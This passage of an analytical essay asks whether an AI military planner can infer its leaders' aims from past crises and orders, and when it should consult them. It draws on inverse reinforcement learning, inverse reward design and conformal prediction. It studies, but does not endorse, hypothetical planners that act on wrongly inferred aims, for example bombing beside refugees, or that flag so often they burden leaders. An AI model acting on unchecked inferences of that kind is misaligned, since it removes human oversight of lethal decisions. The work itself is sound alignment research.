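But the forecasts concerned events abroad, and the good average could still hide poor results in novel crises, such as the one over Cuba in 1962. That September, American intelligence relied on past Soviet behaviour and judged that the Soviet Union would not put missiles there. On the evening of 16 October, the deputy director of the CIA, General Marshall Carter, told Kennedy that the estimators had thought the Soviets would not take the risk. The director, John McCone, had disagreed. The usual explanation did not fit the number of air-defence missiles Moscow was sending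 to Cuba, and he could not see why it would send so many unless it had something to protect.

Analysts who forecast their own leaders' aims would have better access than those who study Moscow or Tehran, but I know of no comparable study of how accurate their forecasts are. It would not be hard to run one if staff officers recorded which terms they expect the president to accept, with dates and percentages, and someone scored the forecasts a year later. Without such a baseline, it is difficult to say whether an AI planner that is 80% accurate in a novel crisis is worse than the people it would assist.

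### Which crises people remember

Cuba, Korea and Iran are poor evidence of how often leaders' aims change, because the change is part of why these crises are studied. Crises in which a government states its aims, achieves them and stops get less attention. The Gulf War is a partial exception. On 8 August 1990, President George H. W. Bush named his goals, chiefly the withdrawal of Iraqi forces from Kuwait and the return of its government. In February 1991 he urged Iraqis to force Saddam Hussein aside, much as Trump later addressed the Iranians. Yet he halted the ground war after about 100 hours, when Kuwait was free and the road to Baghdad was largely open, so a planner that relied on the August list would have judged his aims correctly.

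Selection can make changes in leaders' aims look much more common than they are. If aims change in one crisis in ten, and historians are five times as likely to study a crisis closely when aims change, then aims will have changed in about 36% of the closely studied crises. A better estimate would need a list of crises chosen without regard to their outcomes, with leaders' objectives coded at the start and again at fixed intervals.

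Even if leaders rarely changed their aims on average, that would not justify using the planner in a novel crisis, because long wars and unfamiliar threats probably give leaders more occasions to change their minds than short wars and routine threats do. But a planner that learned mainly from famous crises would overestimate how often leaders change course in routine ones. It would expect them to do so about as often as Truman did, and would keep interrupting them with questions they had already answered.

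## Theory: what past decisions can reveal about aims in a new situation

Even a complete and unbiased list of past crises would show only what leaders did, and a planner also has to infer why they did it. In computer science, inferring goals from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which is a rule that scores outcomes, and a machine learns behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and tries to find the reward function that explains it.

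Inferring leaders' aims from their past decisions requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's goals lead to their actions. A common choice is the rule of Jeon and colleagues, in which people usually but not always pick the best option by their own standards. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under most such models, several goals fit the same behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of a man who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it.

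Collecting more past decisions may not reveal the leaders' aims. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several goals can fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. This can happen when two features of past cases always occurred together. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) studies this problem in the human ratings that train chatbots. Suppose that every ally the leaders defended also supplied them with oil. The record cannot show whether they fought for the alliance or for the oil, however many wars it contains. A preference model trained on that record will still give each motive some weighting, and it may predict accurately until an ally without oil comes under attack.

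### Restraint or misjudgement

Suppose a leader has declined to escalate a war three times. He may value restraint, or he may have been willing to escalate but thought it would fail.

Suppose a successful escalation is worth 1 to either kind of leader. A failed one is worth −9 to the restrained leader, who therefore escalates only if the chance of success is above 90%, and −1 to the willing leader, who escalates if it is above 50%. In all three crises the true chance was 60%. Both leaders declined to escalate, the restrained leader after judging the chance correctly and the willing leader after wrongly putting it at 20%.

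In a fourth crisis, the enemy's defences have collapsed, and everyone can see that the chance of success is 80%. The willing leader escalates and the restrained one still declines, so this is the only one of the four crises in which the two explanations predict different decisions.

The planner's confidence before the fourth crisis depends on its assumption about how well leaders judge the odds, which the three refusals cannot test. With β = 5 in the choice rule and equal starting probabilities for the two kinds of leader, a planner that assumes leaders always judge the odds correctly becomes 98% confident of restraint and gives escalation in the fourth crisis a probability of about 2%. If it instead assumes that a willing leader would have misjudged the odds in the way described above, it is only 54% confident of restraint and puts the probability of escalation at about 45%.

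Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person's behaviour into a goal and a method of turning goals into actions, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes. For any goal and any behaviour, some method leads from one to the other, because a method could ignore the goal and always produce that behaviour. So without assumptions about how a leader errs, his behaviour rules out no goal. More observation would not help, since the theorem already assumes perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every situation.

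Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simple explanations of a leader's behaviour favours absurd ones, when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both his goal and his method of pursuing it. Two such explanations are that the leader has no goals and just acts this way, and that he wants to perform exactly the actions he performed, for their own sake. These are short because they contain almost nothing beyond the information needed to reproduce the behaviour, which any explanation must include. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account is probably longer because it must also specify how strongly each bias affects this particular person.

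Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. We can turn any realistic account of a leader who wants peace into an account of one who wants war by reversing both his goal and his method, so that he always does what serves his new goal worst. The two leaders behave in exactly the same way, and the program that describes the second is hardly any longer.

Nobody would believe this about a real president. People often agree about each other's motives, which Armstrong and Mindermann explain by shared assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. Designers could build these "normative assumptions" into a planner, so the theorem doesn't make it hopeless to infer leaders' aims. But some of the planner's confidence will come from its designers' beliefs about how leaders make mistakes, and no archive of decisions can check those beliefs by itself.

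Other evidence can narrow down a leader's possible aims once a planner has some such assumptions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a strong hand and calls. She may want Bob's money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect him to win because he seems confident. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would usually show which she wants. A leader's decisions in a crisis where the odds were plain would usually reveal his aims in the same way. Minutes recording the leader's expected chance of success would also help, if he spoke candidly.

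### Carrying an aim into new conditions

Skalse and Abate show that when an algorithm learns a goal under one set of conditions and uses it under another, the standard behavioural models guarantee nothing about the results, even if the probabilities of each action's outcomes have changed only slightly.

To see why, suppose that crossing a river has led to a truce half the time and to a wider war half the time, and that the leaders' decisions show they value this gamble at 10. They might value both outcomes at 10, or a truce at 1,010 and a wider war at −990, or the reverse. If the chance of a truce rises to 60%, crossing the river is worth 10, 210 or −190 to them, respectively.

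This is a worst case, and a sensible planner would give almost no weight to the possibility that leaders value a wider war at 1,010. But errors in the behavioural model cause a similar problem. Skalse and Abate find that if the modeller is even slightly wrong about how much leaders discount the future, there is no guarantee that the inferred goal is close to the true one. They recommend using the method cautiously and testing the goals it produces.

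Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, get a more hopeful result from stronger assumptions. They assume that the goal is a weighted sum of known features and that an expert pursues it nearly optimally, with a known amount of randomness. The learner can choose the environments in which it watches the expert. In simplified form, its loss in a new environment is at most about

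$$\frac{a}{N} + b$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $a$ depends mainly on how many aspects of the goal there are to learn. The second term, $b$, measures how much the new environment depends on aspects of the goal that none of the old environments could reveal. More demonstrations in the old environments shrink the first term and leave $b$ as it was.

Fifty more border clashes would give a war planner a better estimate of how leaders handle border clashes, but $b$ would remain in a novel crisis. Well-chosen exercises could reduce it. A staff that could not tell restraint from misjudgement could give the leader an imaginary crisis in which the odds are plain. In one experiment by Villin and colleagues, a learner that chose which mazes to watch did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through all the mazes did with 100. The first learner often picked mazes with no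 route to any goal, because the expert's behaviour there was informative. An exercise about a situation no leader would expect to face might be useful for the same reason. But leaders know that an exercise isn't a war, and may choose more boldly than they would in a real one.

The theory also suggests how the planner might flag a crisis that depends on weights past cases left undetermined. It can calculate whether this is so if it has a list of the features that matter to its leaders and knows how actions work in the new crisis. Knowing how actions work is a demanding condition. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats errors about how the new environment works as a separate source of loss, on top of the loss from errors about the goal.

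### Orders as evidence

A planner also has its leaders' orders, which state an objective directly. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating a stated objective as evidence about what its author wants, rather than as a definition of it. Their method has four steps:

1. List the aims the author might have, with a starting probability for each.
2. Identify the situations the author had in mind when writing the objective.
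3. For each possible aim, work out how good the results of following the objective would be in those situations.
4. Raise the probability of aims for which the objective would have worked well there, and lower the rest.

In plain notation, the last step is

$$P(\text{aim} \mid \text{order}) \;\propto\; P(\text{aim}) \times \frac{e^{\beta V}}{Z}$$

Here $V$ measures how well following the order serves that aim in the situations its author had in mind. $Z$ is the sum of the same exponential over all the orders the author could have given, and $\beta$ measures how good the author is at writing orders that serve the aim.

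Suppose leaders order their forces to destroy a group of missile launchers while losing as few soldiers as possible, and are not thinking about refugees when they write the order. The forces can bomb the launchers and lose 5 soldiers, or raid them on the ground and lose 40. Eliminating the launchers is worth 100 points, and each soldier's death subtracts 1. The planner considers three aims the leaders might have. Under the third, the leaders want to study the launchers, so a raid that captures them is worth an extra 60 points.

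The forces then find 200 refugees sheltering beside the launchers. Bombing would kill all of them and a raid would kill 10.

| Possible aim | Bombing, no refugees | Raid, no refugees | Bombing, refugees nearby | Raid, refugees nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the launchers; refugees do not count | 95 | 60 | 95 | 60 |
| Destroy the launchers; a refugee counts as much as a soldier | 95 | 60 | −105 | 50 |
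| Capture the launchers; refugees do not count | 95 | 120 | 95 | 120 |

For simplicity, let the only other possible order be to capture the launchers, and let β be 0.1. Leaders with either of the first two aims would then give the actual order 97% of the time, and leaders who wanted a capture 8% of the time. If the three aims start out equally likely, their probabilities after the order are 48%, 48% and 4%. The order nearly eliminates the capture aim but does not change the odds between the first two, because both lead to the same order when no refugees are in view.

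A planner that took the order literally would bomb. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a cautious rule, under which the planner draws a sample of possible aims and picks the plan with the best worst-case score across the sample. Bombing could score as low as −105 and the raid no lower than 50, so the cautious planner chooses the raid. The rule needs a common reference point to compare scores across aims, and here doing nothing scores zero under all three aims.

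"Inverse Reward Design" tests the method on a simulated robot whose designer had planned for grass, dirt and a target but forgot that there might be lava. A robot that followed the stated objective literally often drove into the lava. One that used inverse reward design and the cautious rule mostly avoided it, because nothing in the designer's map showed whether lava was acceptable.

Caution also has disadvantages. The robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava, and the raid sacrifices 35 more soldiers than bombing, with no benefit if the leaders really don't count refugees. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) offers a way to measure when there is too little evidence for a safe choice. The method calculates the most each plan could lose compared with the best plan for the true aim, then chooses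 the plan with the smallest maximum loss. If the order has ruled out the capture aim, that plan is the raid, and its maximum loss is 35. A designer could have the planner consult its leaders whenever this number exceeded some limit.

The method also depends on knowing what the leaders had in mind, which is much harder to establish for a president than for a robot's designer. Suppose a staff paper mentioned the refugees but the president never read it. A planner that assumed he had read it would reason that someone who valued refugees would hardly have given an order that led to bombing them. With the numbers above, it would put the probability that he values their lives below one in a million. Staff could reduce this risk by having leaders separately state their objectives for several described scenarios. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines objectives for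 different environments in this way, and finds that it makes the designer's work easier and the results better.

### Aims missing from the list

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the planner starts by giving the three aims 70%, 10% and 20%, the order moves them to about 86%, 12% and 2%. A planner that maximises the average score then prefers bombing, by 70 to 60. With equal starting probabilities, it would have preferred the raid, by 57 to −1. The cautious rule depends less on the starting probabilities, but it can only guard against aims that appear in its sample. A sample of 50 would miss an aim with a 1% probability about 60% of the time.

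Now suppose the planner has no way to represent refugees, so the second aim isn't on its list. Bombing scores 95 under both remaining aims, so the cautious rule recommends bombing. If the order has ruled out the capture aim, Lazzati and Metelli's measure falls from 35 to 0, its safest possible value. Nothing in these calculations would flag the missing aim.

Bayes's rule cannot correct this, because an aim that starts with zero probability keeps it whatever the leaders do. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) criticizes inverse reward design for inferring which aim on the list is right without checking whether any of them is. A longer record can make things worse. According to *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020), standard Bayesian averaging settles on a single model as data accumulate, even when all the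 models are wrong.

The way a planner describes the world can also hide an aim. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a robot that received only the output of a classifier, which sorted all terrain into grass, dirt or target. The robot did much worse with this input because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. Similarly, targeting software that labelled everyone near a launcher as its crew would mislabel any refugees there.

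One remedy is a longer list of possible aims. Earlier experiments with machine assistants mostly used ten or fewer possible goals, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about $10^{400}$. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the theoretical extreme, which includes every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight, but no computer can carry out the calculation exactly. Even a long list can miss what matters, since it can contain $10^{400}$ ways to weigh launchers against soldiers and still omit refugees. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) still starts from a fixed list of possible preferences. A longer list will also contain more aims that fit the record, so a cautious planner with a very long list may find no plan it can accept.

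De Font-Reaulx thinks a planner could infer a person's unknown aims from more basic ones. For example, he is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, though he has never seen the stranger near one, because the stranger presumably values being healthy. On this account, an outcome's value to a person is its worth in itself plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person values. *GIFT* (2026) takes a similar approach with robots, tying learned goals to a person's broader intent so that the goals carry over to new situations.

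The planner would probably learn from this that refugee deaths are bad, but it is less likely to learn how bad. Suppose the leaders care about refugees only because their deaths might break up a coalition worth 500 points. If the leaders think bombing would raise the chance of a break-up by 30 percentage points, bombing has an expected loss of 150 points and the raid is better. If they think it would raise the chance by only 5 percentage points, the expected loss is 25 points and bombing is better. The planner has to know what its leaders believe as well as what they value, which was also the difficulty with the leader who declined to escalate.

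A list of aims can also omit the possibility that the leaders have no settled ranking, as when they form a preference while deciding. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about which goals a person has from uncertainty about whether the person has a consistent set of goals at all. People who have to choose between options they cannot compare may choose differently from one day to the next, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that this makes a fully rational person look error-prone. A planner that assumes a ranking exists would attribute the inconsistency to chance when it should ask the leaders to decide.

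An easier precaution is to reserve some probability for "none of these". *Bayesian Predictive Decision Synthesis* (2022) does this in forecasting by adding a fall-back model that spreads its predictions widely and gains weight when the listed models predict badly. Suppose the planner without refugees on its list reserves 5%, and the president vetoes the bombing. If a veto had a probability of 1% under the listed aims and 50% under the fall-back, the reserve rises to about 72%. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues handle such surprises by having robots learn less from a correction when none of their possible goals explains it well. After such a surprise, staff could add the missing aim, and according to *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025), the odds of the old aims relative to one another would stay the same.

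The size of the reserve is a guess, and a large reserve makes the planner ask more often. In the earlier example, the planner was supposed to ask once its chance of error exceeded 5%. With a permanent reserve of 5%, any further doubt would make it ask, even in the most routine crisis. The reserve also grows only after the leaders do something that the listed aims made unlikely. The order to destroy the launchers was no surprise, so it would have left the reserve at about 5%, and the planner would have learned of its mistake from the veto, or from the reaction to the bombing if nobody vetoed it.

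## What conformal prediction guarantees, and when the guarantee fails

A planner's probabilities, including any it reserves for unlisted aims, rest on assumptions that the historical record may be unable to test. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, checks how well a model's probabilities did in past cases, then returns a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the true one. The guarantee holds regardless of how leaders think or how good the model is, provided the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the past cases and the new one would not change their joint probability. That assumption is in doubt in a novel crisis.

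### The method with 39 past crises

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, uses past cases that the model did not train on. Suppose the designers hold back 39 crises in which they know what the leaders wanted, and will accept an error rate of 10%. They then take four steps:

1. Run the model on each of the 39 crises and note the probability it gave to the true aim.
2. Score each crisis as 1 minus that probability, so that a high score means a bad surprise.
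3. Sort the scores and take the 36th smallest as the threshold. The rank is 90% of 40, which is the number of past crises plus the new one.
4. In the new crisis, keep every aim whose score, again 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the threshold.

If the 36th smallest score is 0.85, the planner keeps every aim to which it gives a probability of at least 15%. Suppose it gives restoration 80%, a settlement 17% and removal of the hostile government 3%. The set then contains restoration and a settlement, and the planner flags because there is more than one aim. If the probabilities are 97%, 2% and 1%, as after the speech in the earlier example, the set contains only restoration. The planner then doesn't flag, even if the leaders want to remove the hostile government and gave the speech to hold a coalition together.

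The cut-off is as low as 15% because the model gave the true aim a probability of 15% or less in four of the 39 crises. A better model would have a higher cut-off. If the 36th smallest score were 0.40, an aim would need a probability of at least 60% to be included, and a forecast of 80%, 17% and 3% would leave only restoration. A forecast of 50%, 30% and 20% would leave no aims, which should also count as a flag.

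### Why exchangeability gives the guarantee

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, prove the guarantee by imagining that someone has all the scores but has forgotten which belongs to the new case. In the planner's case there are 40 scores, one of them for the true aim in the new crisis. If the crises are exchangeable, each of the 40 is equally likely to be the new one. The chance that it is among the 36 smallest is therefore 36/40, or 90%. When it is, it does not exceed the threshold, so the set contains the true aim. (Ties between scores can only raise the coverage, which is how often the sets contain the true answer.)

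This argument doesn't depend on how the model arrived at its probabilities, so it works for a language model, a preference model, or even a useless model. A model that always gave each of the three aims a probability of one third would score two thirds in every past crisis, so the planner would keep all three aims every time. Its coverage would be perfect, but it would flag every crisis, however routine.

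Exchangeability is weaker than the usual assumption that cases are independent draws from one distribution, but it is still a strong assumption to make about historical cases. Leaders retire, and their successors learn from the last war. A planner would also change the record once leaders began to follow its advice. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem in control systems, where a guarantee may lapse when the system updates its own policies, because the new policies can change the distribution of future scores.

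### Coverage is an average over crises

Even with exchangeable cases, 90% coverage is an average over all the crises the planner might face, so the planner can achieve it and still fail in novel ones. The same is true of a low calibration error. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reaches 90% coverage because it has memorised 90% of a population, though it fails on everyone else.

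Ideally, the planner would have 90% coverage in each kind of crisis separately. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, for numerical predictions, no method can guarantee this for all distributions without producing intervals of infinite expected length. The equivalent for a planner would be listing nearly every possible aim nearly every time.

Designers can make the guarantee more specific to the type of crisis by sorting past crises into groups and calculating a threshold for each group. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also covers a localized method, which gives past cases more weight the more closely they resemble the new one. Both approaches need similar past cases, and a novel crisis has few or none.

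The guarantee also averages over which past cases happen to be sampled. Thirty-nine crises are a small sample and may happen to be easy ones. If the crises are independent draws from one distribution, there is about a 14% chance that the resulting threshold covers less than 85% of future crises, and a 3% chance that it covers less than 80%.

The guarantee is also only about the aims that the designers recorded for past crises, and those records may be wrong. For years, the public account of the Cuban missile crisis left out the US promise to remove its missiles from Turkey. A planner calibrated on such accounts would have 90% coverage of the aims that governments later admitted.

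### How many past crises the planner needs

With eight past crises and an error rate of 10%, the rank in the third step is 90% of nine, or 8.1, which rounds up to nine. There is no ninth score, so the threshold is infinite and the planner keeps every aim. For an error rate of $\alpha$, the planner needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ past crises before it can rule out any aim.

| Error rate | Fewest past crises | Threshold with 39 past crises |
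|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 36th smallest score |
| 5% | 19 | 38th smallest score |
| 1% | 99 | None; the planner always keeps every aim |

At these minimums of nine, 19 or 99 crises, the threshold is the largest score in the record, so a single unusual crisis or mistaken label can determine how cautious the planner is.

Higher stakes require a longer record of past crises. The largest loss in the ask-or-act example required an error rate of at most 1%. Conformal prediction could support that rate only with at least 99 past crises, and no president has had that many. Even 39 would mean pooling crises from several governments, whose leaders may have wanted different things. Exercises could supply hundreds of cases, but the guarantee would then apply only to what leaders choose in exercises.

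Holding back cases also leaves fewer for training. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes an older method, full conformal prediction, that uses every case for both training and calibration. It retrains the model with each possible answer filled in for the new case, so three possible aims require three rounds of training for each forecast. This is practical for a small preference model but requires a great deal of computing for a large language model.

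### Giving past crises different weights

Tibshirani and colleagues extended conformal prediction to covariate shift, which for the planner means new circumstances with stable aims. Each past crisis gets a weight equal to the likelihood ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{probability of circumstances } x \text{ now}}{\text{probability of circumstances } x \text{ in the record}}$$

If disputes between nuclear powers are twice as common now as in the record, each past dispute of that kind gets a weight of 2. The method also gives the new crisis a weight and treats its score as infinite, in case it turns out to be more surprising than any crisis in the record. The threshold is the smallest score with at least 90% of the total weight at or below it.

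Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA airfoils. In each of 5,000 trials, they resampled the test cases to favour certain frequencies and flow conditions. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage without this resampling and 82.2% with it. Coverage rose to 90.8% with the correct weights and 91.0% with weights estimated from the data.

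In an unusual crisis, the weighted method can leave the planner with every aim. If the 39 past crises each have a weight of 1 and the new one has a weight of $w$, the infinite score has a share of

$$\frac{w}{39 + w}$$

of the total. Once $w$ exceeds about 4.3, this share is more than 10%, no finite threshold reaches 90%, and the planner keeps every aim. If the new crisis lies entirely outside past experience, the denominator of its likelihood ratio is zero and its weight is infinite, so the result is the same. Strictly speaking, the theorem excludes this last case, because it assumes that the old conditions could have produced anything the new ones can. But a planner that keeps every aim on its list can only miss an aim that was never on the list.

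A small software decision could remove this warning. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the weights with random forests, a standard classifier. About 2% of the time, the forest gave a probability of 100% that a case came from the new conditions. This produced infinite weights, which caused numerical trouble, so they limited the forest's probabilities to between 1% and 99%, which caps a weight at 99. With 39 past crises of weight 1, the planner would still keep every aim. With 1,000 exercise cases of weight 1, the new crisis would have only 9% of the total weight, and the planner might return a single aim in a crisis unlike any it had seen.

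The weights are also hard to estimate. The classifier needs many examples of the new conditions to learn to tell them from the old ones. These examples don't need to include the leaders' aims, but a planner facing the first crisis of its kind has only one example. And if the circumstances look familiar but the leaders' aims have changed, the weights will all be close to 1 and the method will barely adjust for the change.

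### Adjusting after each error

Another repair makes no assumption about what has changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error rate after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate the method uses in round $t$, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it did not. The step size $\gamma$ controls how much $\alpha_t$ changes after each round. $\alpha_t$ falls after a miss, which tends to make the next set larger, and rises a little after a success.

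Gibbs and Candès tried this on daily stock-market volatility with a 90% target. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, ordinary conformal prediction fell far short of the target during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adjusted version stayed close to it. The method suited this task because each prediction could be checked against the actual volatility every day.

Their guarantee covers only the long-run average error rate. With a target of 10% and the step size they used, 0.005, the average error rate after $T$ rounds is within $181/T$ of the target. For the first 181 rounds this bound is at least 1, so any error rate satisfies it. After 1,810 rounds, the average is guaranteed to be within ten percentage points of the target. The method also adjusts slowly. A planner with 39 past crises would have to miss the true aim 17 times in a row before it started keeping every aim.

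With a step size of 0.1, a single miss would make it keep every aim for the next two rounds, but its sets would grow and shrink abruptly. An earlier bound by Gibbs and Candès on short-term coverage required the size of the shift to be known, among other conditions. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) proves a similar bound without those conditions. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) still needs a stream of outcomes, but it adapts faster by correcting earlier predictions as new data arrive. In two simulations with a sudden shift and a 90% target, its coverage averaged 90.5% and 90.3%, with narrower intervals than the methods it was compared with.

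Nobody will observe 181 wars, but one war can contain hundreds of smaller decisions. If leaders approve or veto a list of proposed strikes every day, the planner can predict each answer and adjust when it is wrong. This could reveal a change of aims in familiar circumstances, which weighting cannot do. But the change would show up only after some wrong predictions, and the first decisions of a war may matter most. The feedback would also be incomplete, since the planner might never learn that a president would have objected to a strike nobody showed him.

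### How far coverage can fall

Barber and colleagues ask how much coverage a planner could lose by using conformal prediction on cases that are not exchangeable. They compare the probability distribution of a list of scores, such as the planner's 40, before and after swapping the new crisis with an old one. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. It is 0 if the swap leaves the distribution unchanged and 1 if one could always tell from the scores whether the swap had been made.

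For ordinary conformal prediction with $n$ past cases, the loss of coverage is at most

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the distance for a swap with past case $i$. If every distance is at most 0.3, the 39 past crises allow a loss of up to $39 \times 0.3 / 40$, or about 29 percentage points. Coverage of 90% can then fall to about 61%.

A distance of 0.3 isn't extreme. If a swap were as likely as not, someone who saw only the scores could guess whether it had happened with at most 65% accuracy. If every distance were above about 0.92, the formula would guarantee no coverage. Barber and colleagues say that when a new case is nothing like the old ones, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

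The bound depends on the scores rather than on the circumstances themselves. Coverage will therefore hold in a crisis with a new weapon, a new region and a new enemy if the model predicts the leaders' aims as well as before. But nobody can calculate the distances from a single new crisis, and Barber and colleagues leave open whether a method could detect from the data that its coverage is about to fail.

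They suggest giving less weight to past cases that seem less relevant, with weights chosen before looking at the data. Suppose the ten most recent crises each have a distance of only 0.1 from the new one. A planner that used only those ten could lose at most $10 \times 0.1 / 11$, or about nine points of coverage, leaving 81%. Its threshold would be the largest of the ten scores, so it would probably flag more often. If every weight were zero, it would lose no coverage, but it would keep every aim in every crisis.

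Barber and colleagues tested conformal prediction on real data by predicting how the Democratic vote in each American county changed between 2016 and 2020. They trained on 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and tested on 1,957 counties elsewhere, as if the eastern results had come in first. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 74.3% of the test counties. Giving more weight to counties with similar populations in 2016 raised this to 82.0%, and also using the weights to fit the model raised it to 84.0%. The weights helped, but coverage still fell short of the target, even though the shift was only from one part of a country to another in the same election.

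The bound is a worst case, and actual coverage is often better. When *C-GRPO* (2026) calibrated a language model on school mathematics problems and tested it on graduate-level science questions, coverage stayed well above the theoretical minimum. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) replaces total variation with a distance that is often much smaller, which generally gives a tighter bound. A planner's designers cannot use either result to determine how different the next crisis will be.

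### Recent methods for unknown shifts

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are meant to maintain coverage when the shift is unknown in advance, but they all need some other information about the new conditions.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) assumes that new cases come from a mixture of known kinds, in unknown proportions. Designers might sort past crises into border disputes, hostage-takings and attacks on allies. A classifier would estimate which kind the new crisis is, and past crises of the likelier kinds would count for more in setting the threshold. The guarantee requires the classifier's probabilities to be accurate on average in each possible mixture. A crisis of a new kind breaks the assumption, but the probabilities wouldn't reveal this because they still have to add up to 100% over the old kinds.

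Zhou and colleagues' method does not limit how the new conditions may differ from the old ones, but it needs a small sample of cases from the new conditions with known answers. Part of the sample trains an "audit" model to predict when the old model will be wrong, and the rest sets the threshold. A planner would need several earlier crises of the new kind in which the leaders' aims were known, and an unprecedented crisis would not have these.

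Cases without known answers are easier to get. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the model's own guesses in place of the missing answers, and randomises some of them where the model is unsure. The guarantee depends on how good the original model was and on a limit to how much the cases with each answer have changed. For example, crises in which leaders want a settlement could look somewhat different from earlier ones, but not completely different. In tests on images, the method reduced the loss of coverage and returned larger sets. If a planner was confidently wrong about leaders' aims, the method would calibrate it using those wrong guesses.

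Designers who can estimate the weights only roughly could give a range for each. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) does this for numerical forecasts, which become less precise as the shift grows. The same idea applies to the weighted threshold. Suppose the new crisis has an estimated weight of 3 and each of the 39 old ones a weight of 1. The new crisis then has 7% of the total weight, and the planner can still rule out some aims. If any weight could be half or double its estimate, the new crisis could have up to 24%, and a cautious planner would keep every aim. The ranges have to contain the true weights, though, and designers have little basis for choosing them in a novel crisis.

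Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, look inside the model for signs that a case is unfamiliar. A neural network gives each answer a raw score, and a formula called softmax converts these scores into probabilities using only the differences between them. Raw scores of 10, 6.1 and 5.4 therefore give the same probabilities as raw scores of 3, −0.9 and −1.6, about 97%, 2% and 1%. The lower scores may mean that the network was trained on few cases like the present one, but the probabilities don't show this.

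In tests by Akhavan Attar and colleagues, the network was 100% confident about one image and 99.8% confident about another, which it got wrong, ranking the true answer 27th. Free energy, a measure based on the overall level of the raw scores, differed clearly between the two, at 32.5 for the first and 14.1 for the second (with the sign reversed, so that higher means more familiar). The researchers use this measure to enlarge the prediction sets for unfamiliar cases. When they showed a brain scan to a network trained on ordinary photographs, their method returned a much larger set than the standard method did.

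This method might catch some of the planner's confident errors in new circumstances. But its formal guarantee is still that of ordinary conformal prediction, which assumes exchangeability, and it would probably miss a change in leaders' aims in a crisis that looked familiar.

### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system from Princeton and Google DeepMind that decides when a robot should ask for help by counting the answers in a conformal set. The language models it used are long out of date, but the design is close to what a planner would need.

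A person gives the robot an instruction that may be ambiguous, such as "put the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. The language model proposes four possible next steps, the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. KnowNo uses the same score as the planner's example, 1 minus the probability of the correct option, and sets the threshold from 400 past scenarios. If only one option meets the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to a person, who chooses one or supplies the right action if it isn't listed.

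In one experiment by Ren and colleagues, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the model knew. The target success rate was 75%. They ran 50 trials with KnowNo and 50 with a simpler method, which added options until their stated probabilities reached a chosen total. They tuned the simpler method to plan as well as KnowNo, so that they could compare how much help each method needed.

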